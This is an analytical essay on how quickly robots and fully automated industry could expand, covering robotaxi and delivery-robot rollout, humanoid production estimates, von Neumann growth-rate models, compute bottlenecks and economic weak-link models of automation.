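Lee expects robots to spread slowly because earlier ones did. He recalls that ten years ago the software of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Waymo now has a working product but still covers only part of the United States. It had opened to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* ("4 million trips a month?"; Herger, 2026) gives Bloomberg figures that add up to a fleet of at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Even if the fleet doubled every year, it would take about eight years to reach a million.

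Waymo's cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, roughly 24 per car each day, but they drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Brooks says people monitor driverless taxis remotely and sometimes send them instructions.

Starship makes a simpler machine, a box on wheels that delivers lunch at four miles an hour. When Lee saw one on a university campus six years ago, it worked so well that he expected such robots to be everywhere soon. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee doubts that the company needed a major hardware breakthrough. He suspects that it had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, still needed people to maintain them, and had thin profit margins.

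General-purpose models weaken the comparison with Waymo. Waymo spent years on one task, while a general model learns many at once and can adapt to another within days. Mistakes also tend to do less harm. A laundry robot can start earning money while it still needs help 8% of the time, whereas a driverless car that failed once in a hundred trips would endanger the public. Even Waymo has sped up now that its system works. In October 2026 it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage within a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is about a sixth of the area it covered in September, according to Bloomberg's figures.

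The Starship case is harder to dismiss, because better software does little about worn motors, the need for maintenance staff or thin margins. Binder replies that AI workers able to do any job would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new kind of vehicle. He adds that a delay of a few years matters little when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He may be right about AI that capable, which could also help design more durable robots. But today's models still need demonstrations, testing and human backup for each new job, so Starship is probably the better guide to how quickly robots will spread over the next few years.

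Robots are likely to reach some parts of the AI supply chain much sooner than others. Moving earth for a data centre or packing parts in a warehouse involves repeated tasks, and most mistakes are easy to correct. A 99% success rate would be excellent for that work but alarmingly low for repairing an EUV machine, where one mistake could be ruinous and the robot may have no demonstration to learn from.

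## How fast could robots and automated factories multiply?

Even robots that could do any manual job would have to be manufactured. With people running the factories, the world could probably make a few million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. If robots and AI systems did all the work, including building new factories, industry could double its output every one to two years, though the first doubling would take longer. These estimates all assume robots far more capable than those in the last section.

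### Robots from ordinary factories

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
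| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The trend for humanoids is the fastest but also the least reliable, because it starts from very small numbers and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The trend has held so far. If output kept doubling every six months, factories would have made about 21,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 and just over 22,000 from two research firms, but also a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000.

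Another Chinese industry body puts the country's first-half humanoid shipments above 40,000 and says the robots have moved past small trials into routine use (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports the same total but describes the robots as working on trial factory lines. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, thinks the industry has shown that it can build humanoids in large numbers, but not yet that they work reliably and cheaply enough to justify building so many.

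Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as factories could make. They first looked at how fast production grew when wars caused similar surges in demand.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the surge |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
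| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |

In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. Denain and Rivière applied this increase to a surge at the end of 2027, when they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that rate every nine months. Output would then grow 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, reaching roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year after three years.

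Wartime production is an imperfect guide to how fast robot production could grow. Governments ordered car factories to make tanks, but robot buyers cannot order factories to make robots. On the other hand, robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any of the products in the table, so companies would have more money to spend on removing obstacles.

### Factories and gears

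Denain and Rivière got lower estimates by looking at what a robot factory needs. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, though ten to twelve months is more usual there. In most Western countries, a new factory takes at least two years, but converting an old car plant can take as little as six months.

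Labour would not be a serious obstacle. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Building ten one-gigawatt data centres takes about as many workers as building the factories would.

The parts are a tighter limit. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so most of a robot's joints need a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year, which would be enough for 500,000 humanoids if none were used for anything else. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made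 in 2025.

Reducer suppliers can expand faster than chipmakers because reducers don't need cleanrooms or nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière expect production to quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could rise 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. But other parts would run short before then. Current world output would supply enough torque sensors for only 1.25 million humanoids and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million, though the public figures probably understate both. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

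After a surge at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of full production. Denain and Rivière conclude that output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.

Even ten million robots would add little to the world's supply of labour. Working around the clock at human speed, they would do as much as 42 million people working 40 hours a week, while billions of people do physical work today. But they could make a big difference to a single industry such as the AI supply chain, which employs far fewer than 42 million people.

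### The von Neumann growth rate

Denain and Rivière assumed that people would still manage and staff the factories, and they left out robots that build more robots. Once machines can build more machines without human labour, physical production could accelerate rapidly, in what is called an industrial explosion.

Imagine an economy that makes only one thing, a machine that builds copies of itself. Each machine builds 0.7 machines a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. If every new machine immediately starts building others, the stock grows at a yearly rate of

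$$g=0.7-0.1=0.6$$

and doubles in (ln 2)/0.6 = 1.16 years, or 14 months. This is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which it can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The name comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it for an economy with many goods. (New machines add to growth throughout the year, so a rate of 0.6 means 1.8 times as many machines after a year, not 1.6 times.)

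Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculated the rate for a fully automated version of the US economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used government tables for 2017 that record what each of 398 industries buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys ore and electricity, and an aircraft maker buys aluminium. Other tables record how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. The calculation finds the largest g for which

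$$(I-A-D)\,x=g\,B\,x$$

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the goods an industry uses up, D the worn-out equipment it replaces, and B the equipment and buildings it has to own. I is the identity matrix, so Ix is total output. The left side is the output that remains after all industries have replaced the goods they use up and the equipment that wears out. The right side is the new equipment and buildings they need to grow at rate g.

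Only one mix of industries can grow this fast. In that mix, construction makes up almost 20% of output, compared with about 5% today, and machinery makes up 17%, compared with 1%.

Binder first treated labour as free, then added the cost of the robots and compute that would replace workers. He assumed that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one server with eight AI processors can do the mental work of more than a hundred workers. If factories also run day and night, as in a wartime emergency, the economy grows at a rate of 0.788 a year and doubles in about ten and a half months.

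That is much longer than the six weeks in which such a robot could pay for itself, according to Binder's figures. A robot can earn that much only while it has a factory to work in. In a fast-growing economy, most investment goes into buildings, machine tools and power plants, which take much longer to repay their cost.

The table shows how the growth rate changes under other assumptions. The doubling times follow from the rates.

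| Assumption | Yearly growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Robots and compute cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Delay of 6 months for buildings, about 1 for equipment | 0.66 | 13 months |
| Delay of 2 years for buildings, about 1 month for equipment | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries replaces fossil fuels | 0.45 | 18 months |
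| Costlier mining and fuel, plus the shorter delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with almost half of output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder's figures show that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would cut growth by about 40%, though the economy would still double in a year and a half. The cost of machine labour therefore matters more than he suggested in a later article for a general audience, where he wrote that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

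### Construction, energy and consumption

Materials arrive at a building site gradually, so the average delay before they become useful is about half the construction time. A six-month delay in the table therefore means the building takes a year to finish. Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days to build, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish most factories in three to six months.

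Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. In the one-machine economy, if every new machine takes L years to start work, growth falls from r to the value of g that satisfies

$$g=r\,e^{-gL}$$

With r at 0.79 and a delay of two years, g is only 0.37. If better machines doubled r to 1.58, g would rise by less than half, to 0.54. An economy with long delays therefore gains much less from better machines than from faster construction.

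Metals are unlikely to slow growth much. Iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Binder estimates that falling ore quality would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02. Copper would become a more serious problem in an economy ten times the size of today's, because mines would be close to using rock with about 0.1% copper. Below that concentration, the metal is locked inside ordinary minerals, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

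Oil would run short much sooner. Companies could recover about 1,500 billion more barrels with current technology. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and a fivefold increase would take more than the full 1,500 billion. Natural gas would last until the economy was perhaps eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

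An economy that avoided fossil fuels would grow noticeably more slowly, because clean power plants need more equipment for the same output. Binder's combined growth rate of 0.59 per year only partly reflects this. It includes an allowance for costlier energy and mining that lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70, but his separate calculations for a fully clean energy supply give 0.45 to 0.50. Adding the shorter construction delays lowers those rates to roughly 0.40 to 0.44, a doubling every 19 to 21 months. Even these rates may be too high, because the calculation leaves out transmission lines and backup power.

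People would also want to consume some of the output. If they consumed half of it, the clean economy would take more than three years to double. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest more than half to keep up with one another. If two countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years.

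All of these rates are far faster than today's growth, since physical output now takes decades to double.

### Starting from today's economy

The von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools to grow at that rate. So Binder also modelled the transition from the present US economy, assuming that robots can do all the work from the start and that people consume at least as much as they do now.

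Machinery and metal production could double within months, because these industries are small and growth depends on them. Electricity production would take about four years to double, because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. It would double again in another two years. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, roughly in line with the higher end of Denain and Rivière's range.

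How soon the automated sector catches up with the rest of the economy depends surprisingly little on how much investors spend at first. In a simpler version of Binder's model, it takes about five years if the sector receives 13% of national income each year, and about twelve if it receives only 0.1%. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its own growth soon outweighs outside investment.

In the first years, the transition could make shortages worse. Investors in automated factories would bid for machinery and construction workers, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise. AI companies need many of the same things for data centres and fabs, so they would have to outbid these investors before they could benefit from the extra capacity.

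### Factories designed for machines

Binder's central estimate assumes 2017 production methods, with robots replacing the workers. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive, so a robot economy could do better. It would not need offices, canteens or payroll departments, and it could run every plant nearly as well as the best ones.

Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. Building a machine to last 30 years makes sense when the economy grows slowly. If the economy doubled every year, the machine's output would be a negligible share of the economy for most of those 30 years. Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth*, an interview with Binder, discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit such an economy better.

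Some older production methods might also return. A steel mill in 1947 used many more workers but less equipment per tonne than a modern one, which would be worthwhile if labour were almost free. When Binder combined methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017 with the other changes, the growth rate rose to between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

This faster estimate is less certain than the first. Its assumptions about how much cheaper equipment could become are mostly engineering guesswork, and Binder did not recalculate the effects of resource shortages. The changes would also take time to introduce, because somebody would have to design and build the new factories, so they are more likely to speed up the second and third doublings than the first.

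### How fast could growth become?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also estimates that automated industry would at first double about once a year. The paper reaches this figure in two ways.

One estimate compares the value manufacturers add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. For US manufacturers in 2022, the first was about half the second, which suggests that the stock of buildings and equipment could double in two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would roughly offset the cost of labour, and that better management by AI would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

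The other estimate starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories, and building them quickly, would cost extra and lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers would then reduce it to about a year.

The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems, because he was one of two people who suggested the first method to Davidson and Hadshar. Their second method is rougher, and they put less weight on it. When they discuss the real world, they also say the first doublings would probably take "a few years", which is closer to Binder's model of the transition than to his yearly doubling.

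Growth would then speed up as companies learned to make robots more cheaply. If a robot takes half as much work to build, the number of robots can grow twice as fast. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production, and Davidson and Hadshar expect that halving the cost of robots will take one to five. If it takes three, and each of the first three doublings takes a year, the next three would take half a year each, the three after that a quarter of a year each, and so on. The total time would stay under six years however many doublings followed.

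Physical limits would stop this growth long before then or soon after. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power on Earth could raise the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. That is fewer than twelve doublings, or under twelve years if energy use doubled every year. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would allow another billionfold increase. Carl Shulman, a researcher who expects doublings every few months, considers waste heat the hardest limit on Earth to engineer around (80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*).

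Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or even days. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so complex things can copy themselves this quickly. To check whether industry could reach that speed before it ran out of energy, they estimated how many times the number of humanoid robots could double. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 when the paper appeared, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion at 100 watts each. That leaves room for 30 doublings, and in their middle case, the learning from that much production would cut the doubling time to hours.

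But robots are only a small part of what has to grow. Mines, factories and power plants already exist on a large scale, and they could double fewer than twelve times before reaching the limit set by Earth's energy, if they stay about as energy-efficient as they are now. If their costs halve with every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about three and a half weeks at that limit. If each halving takes five doublings, it would fall only to about ten weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower cost declines for any one kind of equipment could hold back the rest.

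A commenter on a forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* raised another difficulty: a solar panel takes time to generate the energy used to make it. To double every week, a solar-powered economy would need panels that generate that much energy within about ten days, even if all their electricity went into making more panels. Doubling times of months therefore seem plausible with gradual improvements to today's technology, but doubling times of days would need something much closer to biology, such as the molecule-sized machines that Davidson and Hadshar describe as the last stage of an industrial explosion.

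### Would advanced chips hold everything back?

Robots need AI processors as well as motors and gears, but ASML's plans would increase the number of EUV machines by only about 25% a year. If every robot needed an advanced processor, the whole machine economy might grow no faster than the supply of chips.

Binder, writing online as djbinder, gave two reasons to doubt this. Chipmaking accounts for only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on chipmaking. The economy could also make up for long construction times by starting more fabs early. If a fab takes three years and the economy grows at 0.788 a year, builders would have to plan for more than ten times current demand. That would be ruinously risky for TSMC now, but it would be easier in the economy Binder models, where AI data centres make up only 0.5% of output.

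Whether chips run short depends mainly on how much compute each robot needs. Binder assumes 10¹⁵ calculations a second per robot, a central estimate of what it takes to match a human brain. A single H100 processor does almost four times as many, so ten million robots working around the clock would need about 2.7 million H100s. Epoch AI's forecast implies that companies will add about 40 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the robots would take less than 7% of that year's supply.

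Robots would not need the whole supply of AI computing power for about another decade if robot production grew 2.2-fold a year and that supply grew only 1.7-fold, the rate ASML's plans imply. But plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain vary by a factor of 10,000. If robots needed 100 times Binder's figure, ten million of them would require 270 million H100s, more than four times all the AI chips likely to exist at the end of 2026. Binder accepts that very high computing needs could slow growth seriously, but he expects the cost of running AI to fall quickly.

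He also admits that he has not studied chipmaking in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his tables. This is a real weakness because the tables treat a dollar spent on EUV machines like a dollar spent on any other tool, but more money would not produce many more EUV machines in the first few years.

A shortage of advanced chips would probably not stop manufacturers from building the first tens of millions of robots, unless each robot needed far more compute than Binder assumes. The shortage would hold back AI itself much more. AI companies already want every advanced processor they can get, and robot makers would compete with them for the same supply.

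### What the AI would have to be able to do

The estimates assume different levels of AI ability, and none predicts when AI will reach the level it assumes. Denain and Rivière assume robots that can do most manual tasks, while people still do the engineering and management. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and that AI engineers and managers are cheap and plentiful.

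Binder assumes AI that can do any job a person could do remotely, at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, since remote work already includes tasks such as animation and mechanical engineering that require it to understand space and movement. He says that current systems are not close, and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed. His calculation does not need AI to replace doctors or babysitters, but robots would have to do essentially all the work in mining, construction, manufacturing and power generation. (The next section considers what happens if some tasks resist automation.)

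Today's robots fall far short of these assumptions. Figure's humanoids completed three familiar chores in new homes only 56% of the time, and a mine or a fab needs robots that can handle unfamiliar faults. Better AI might close the gap quickly, but until it does, the growth rates in this section are weak evidence of how fast industry will expand.

The estimates also leave out laws that might slow or forbid automated factories. Binder thinks such laws would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the factories would soon become much richer than those that did not. He may be right over decades, but at the start slow permits could still add to construction delays, which do the most harm when growth is fast.

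Suppose AI that meets Binder's conditions arrived in 2030. In his model, electricity output would double by about 2034 and double again by about 2036. For the first few years, AI companies would depend mostly on fabs and power plants ordered before 2030, and any faster progress would have to come from software or better use of existing chips. By the late 2030s, the automated economy could be building fabs and power plants on a scale that people could not match.

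## Would the tasks left to people hold back everything else?

The growth rates in the last section assume that machines do essentially all industrial work. If a few essential tasks still needed people, those tasks could limit the output of everything else. Economists call such tasks weak links. In the best-known forecast built on them, AI adds only 15% to incomes by 2060. Growth in that forecast is slow mainly because it assumes that machines will take over tasks about as fast as they have since 1950, and much less because the last few tasks limit output.

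### How weak links work

In 1986 cold weather made the rubber seals of the space shuttle Challenger brittle, and the failure of these small parts destroyed the whole shuttle. Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same idea to automation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, all production requires a fixed set of tasks, which combine through the constant-elasticity formula from the first section. They set σ at 0.3, which makes the tasks strong complements. People and machines are perfect substitutes in each task, so companies use whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people and take over one task after another.

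A company switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so it gains almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have improved much.

Suppose machines could suddenly do unlimited amounts of some tasks, which until then made up a share s of all costs. If nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

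Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti assume that mental work makes up half of all pay, or a third of the economy. Unlimited mental work would then raise output by about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that a later article by Jones puts mental work at half of all inputs and still gets 19%. The formula gives 19% for a share of one half if σ is 0.2, which is the model's value according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

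These gains are small partly because the calculation keeps every worker in the same job. If the people who used to do mental work moved to manual jobs and did them equally well, the number of manual workers would double. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by 48% instead of 19%. If machines also did unlimited amounts of everything except manual labour, output would reach 3.2 times its original level and stop there, a fairly low ceiling for AI that could do mental work but not manual work.

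### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023. They estimate that machines did 33% of its tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Within each task, machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, the sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth.

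In the January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti, continuing this pattern raises output per person only 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The March version lowered the 2060 figure to 13%. The newest figures, from the slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), are 4% by 2040 and 15% by 2060.

The estimates of past automation are the least reliable part of the forecast. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated each one in different years. They call this measurement "heroic", and they warn in the January version that the results could change when they improve it. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers indicated, the yearly advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*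 describes a different measure, based on job descriptions, that shows no net change in automation over two decades. If past automation was slower than Jones and Tonetti estimated, the forecast would probably be even slower.

Better data support the view that tasks are complementary. Computing power has become far cheaper, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, companies would have spent a growing share on them.

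### One task in 20

Binder replies that automation also frees workers for the tasks that remain. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

Suppose 100 people do 20 tasks, with five people on each, and every product needs all 20 tasks in fixed proportions. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks. If the 95 people they replaced stopped working, output could not rise, because five people would still be doing the last task. If all 100 people did the last task instead, they would do 20 times as much of it, and output could rise 20-fold if the machines kept up.

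Fixed proportions correspond to a σ of zero. At higher values, plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work, so the ceiling rises.

| σ | Ceiling if workers stay where they are | Ceiling if they move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 20-fold |
| 0.2 | 2.1-fold | 42-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

At a σ of 0.5, output is

$$Y=\frac{1}{\dfrac{0.95}{M}+\dfrac{0.05}{P}}$$

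where M is the amount of work machines do on their 19 tasks and P the amount people do on theirs, both relative to the start. When everyone moves to the last task, P is 20. As M grows without limit, Y approaches 20/0.05 = 400. Getting halfway there, to 200-fold, would take 380 times as much machine work. The ceiling is so high that the supply of machines would probably limit growth first.

Binder expects engineers to automate the last task before output has grown 20-fold. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, his model of the transition, electricity output grows eightfold in about five to eight years if construction causes no delay. At the growth rates he finds, it would reach 20-fold after roughly six to ten years, which would not give engineers very long.

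The argument works best when many people can learn the remaining task, such as pulling cables. It works poorly for repairing EUV machines, because an accountant would need years of training from experts who are already busy. It also fails if people keep a large share of the work. Even Cold Takes' *Weak Point in Most Important Century*, which predicts that AI will transform the economy, says people could keep only a small and limited set of tasks without slowing things down a lot.

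The AI industry can benefit from the same movement of workers long before machines do 19 tasks in 20, because it employs a small share of the world's workforce and can outbid other employers, as data-centre builders already do for electricians. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as teaching kindergarten, caring for people with dementia and rewiring renovated buildings. Of these, only the rewiring has much to do with making or running chips. AI hardware could therefore grow quickly even if the whole economy grows slowly.

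### The ceiling or the pace?

Jones and Tonetti ran three simulations to test whether tasks left permanently to people would limit incomes. In one, people always keep 3% of tasks. In another, machines eventually do everything, and in the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At the historical pace of automation, incomes in the three simulations are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so a permanent limit does not affect the forecasts for 2040 and 2060.

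The pace makes a huge difference. Jones and Tonetti also ran the model as if the whole economy automated like the computer industry, where machines took over about 4% of the remaining tasks each year. They left σ at 0.3. In Jones's May figures for this case, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, when incomes are 3.2 times their previous trend. In the March version, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. (Real growth would run into physical limits first.)

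Complementarity still slows growth along the way, even when no task stays with people permanently. Jones and Tonetti give a rough test of how much it matters. Growth eventually explodes if

$$\Phi\approx\frac{h+\dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{G}$$

is above 1, where h is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), x is the pace of automation and G is the initial growth of total output (3% a year). At the historical pace of 1.7%, Φ is just under 1. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 brings it to 1.3, but by their rule of thumb the explosion would still be more than 150 years away. Raising the pace to 4% and leaving σ alone brings Φ to about 2, and the explosion comes within about 40 years in their simulation. The forecast is therefore more sensitive to the pace than to σ, unless σ is close to 1.

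Jones's doubt that the pace will jump fits the historical record. Electricity, engines, computers and the internet each automated a great deal of work, yet average US income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. But if people keep automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, machines will need about 175 years to take over 95% of the tasks people do now. Binder's argument assumes AI that can already do nearly all of them. The two sides disagree mostly about whether and when such AI will exist, and only a little about what happens afterwards.

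Bayesian Investor expects robots that match a typical person at general labour by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He points out that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of AI that can learn many kinds of task. He also assumes that AI's rapid progress on mental tasks will carry over to physical ones. Figure's results in new homes don't yet support a date as early as 2030.

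The model also leaves out ways AI could speed up the remaining human work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model improve all tasks through one general stock of knowledge, whereas companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. In the model, better machines also don't make people better at the tasks they keep. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before robots replace them, and an inexperienced technician with expert AI guidance might improve much faster than 0.5% a year.

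The historical pace is probably too slow for mental work, which AI systems are already taking over in software and research. It is a more reasonable guess for manual work until robots become more reliable. That combination would bring the economy closer to the 3.2-fold ceiling calculated above than to either of Jones and Tonetti's main forecasts.

### If physical tasks need far more compute

Robots might also remain scarce because controlling them takes too much compute. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and gripping, tend to be hard for machines, while arithmetic and chess are easy for them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) includes this in a model of an economy with mental and physical work. In the paper's example, replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ calculations if the work is mental and 10²¹ if it is physical.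 AI can take over all the mental work after 11.5 years, but the physical work only after 92 years.

The 92-year wait comes largely from a units error. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI compute at about 10²² calculations per second, which roughly matches Epoch AI's count of chips. But his example uses 10²² per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the example starts with 32 million times too little compute. Correcting this alone reduces the wait to six years.

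Some of his other assumptions are also unrealistic, and they don't all skew the result in the same direction. The example has only about 500,000 workers, and compute grows by just 22% a year. It assumes physical work requires 2.8 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, near the top of the range Bara cites, while Binder's central figure is 10¹⁵. The table changes these assumptions one at a time, keeping each earlier change. It assumes two billion people do physical work for 2,000 hours a year.

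| Assumption changed | Years until compute could replace all physical work |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| World compute in the right units | 6 |
| Two billion workers | 47 |
| Compute grows 1.7-fold a year, as ASML's plans allow | 18 |
| Each robot needs 10¹⁵ calculations a second | 7 |

Even the last figure assumes that robots get all the world's AI compute. A shortage of compute could therefore delay full automation of physical work by a decade or two, but a delay of a century is very unlikely. The corrected example also implies that in 2025 the world already had three million times the compute needed to replace its mental workers. Since AI had not replaced them, compute can't be the only obstacle, and the model doesn't estimate how long the missing software will take to develop.

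Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of compute can automate. Workers would then keep a fixed share of income, half in his example. Output would still grow without limit because he sets σ at 1, which lets ever more mental work make up for scarce physical work. His model is therefore more useful for studying wages than for judging whether growth has a ceiling.

### Regulation, adoption and investment

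Companies may take years to use machines that already work. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans.

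Economists' short-term estimates reflect such delays to different degrees. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. They also cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. Binder objects that Acemoglu's analysis essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the latest national data had begun to show signs of gains from AI.

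Binder notes that people have taken up generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet. This is good evidence about how fast people adopt software, which needs no new factories. Waymo is a better precedent for machines that people must build, maintain and trust near the public.

People may choose to keep some jobs for humans. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) argues that few parents would put an eight-year-old on a school bus without an adult, however well the bus drove itself, and that planes will probably keep their pilots. Such preferences would keep people employed but do little to slow the construction of chip factories. Laws against automated factories would slow it more. Binder expects the factories to move to a neighbouring state or country that allows them, though chip factories depend on suppliers and experienced staff who can't easily follow.

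Even where automated factories are legal, permits could delay the first doubling of electricity output by more than a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, that doubling takes 4.3 years if factories run day and night, the economy invests half its output, and new equipment takes half a year on average to become useful. It takes 5.8 years if permits add another half-year to each project.

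In Binder's model, electricity doubles in under six years even if the economy invests only 20% of its output, as Jones and Tonetti assume, provided construction causes no delay. With 30% invested and a one-year construction delay, doubling takes 6.7 years.

These figures don't include the time companies would take to adopt the robots. If adoption took ten years, half as long as self-driving cars have already taken, electricity output would double 14 to 16 years after robots could first do every job. The wait would probably be shorter, since the first companies to use the robots could start building power plants while others were still deciding.

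Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they expect different economic effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect it to arrive at different times.

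## How long would AI systems depend on people?

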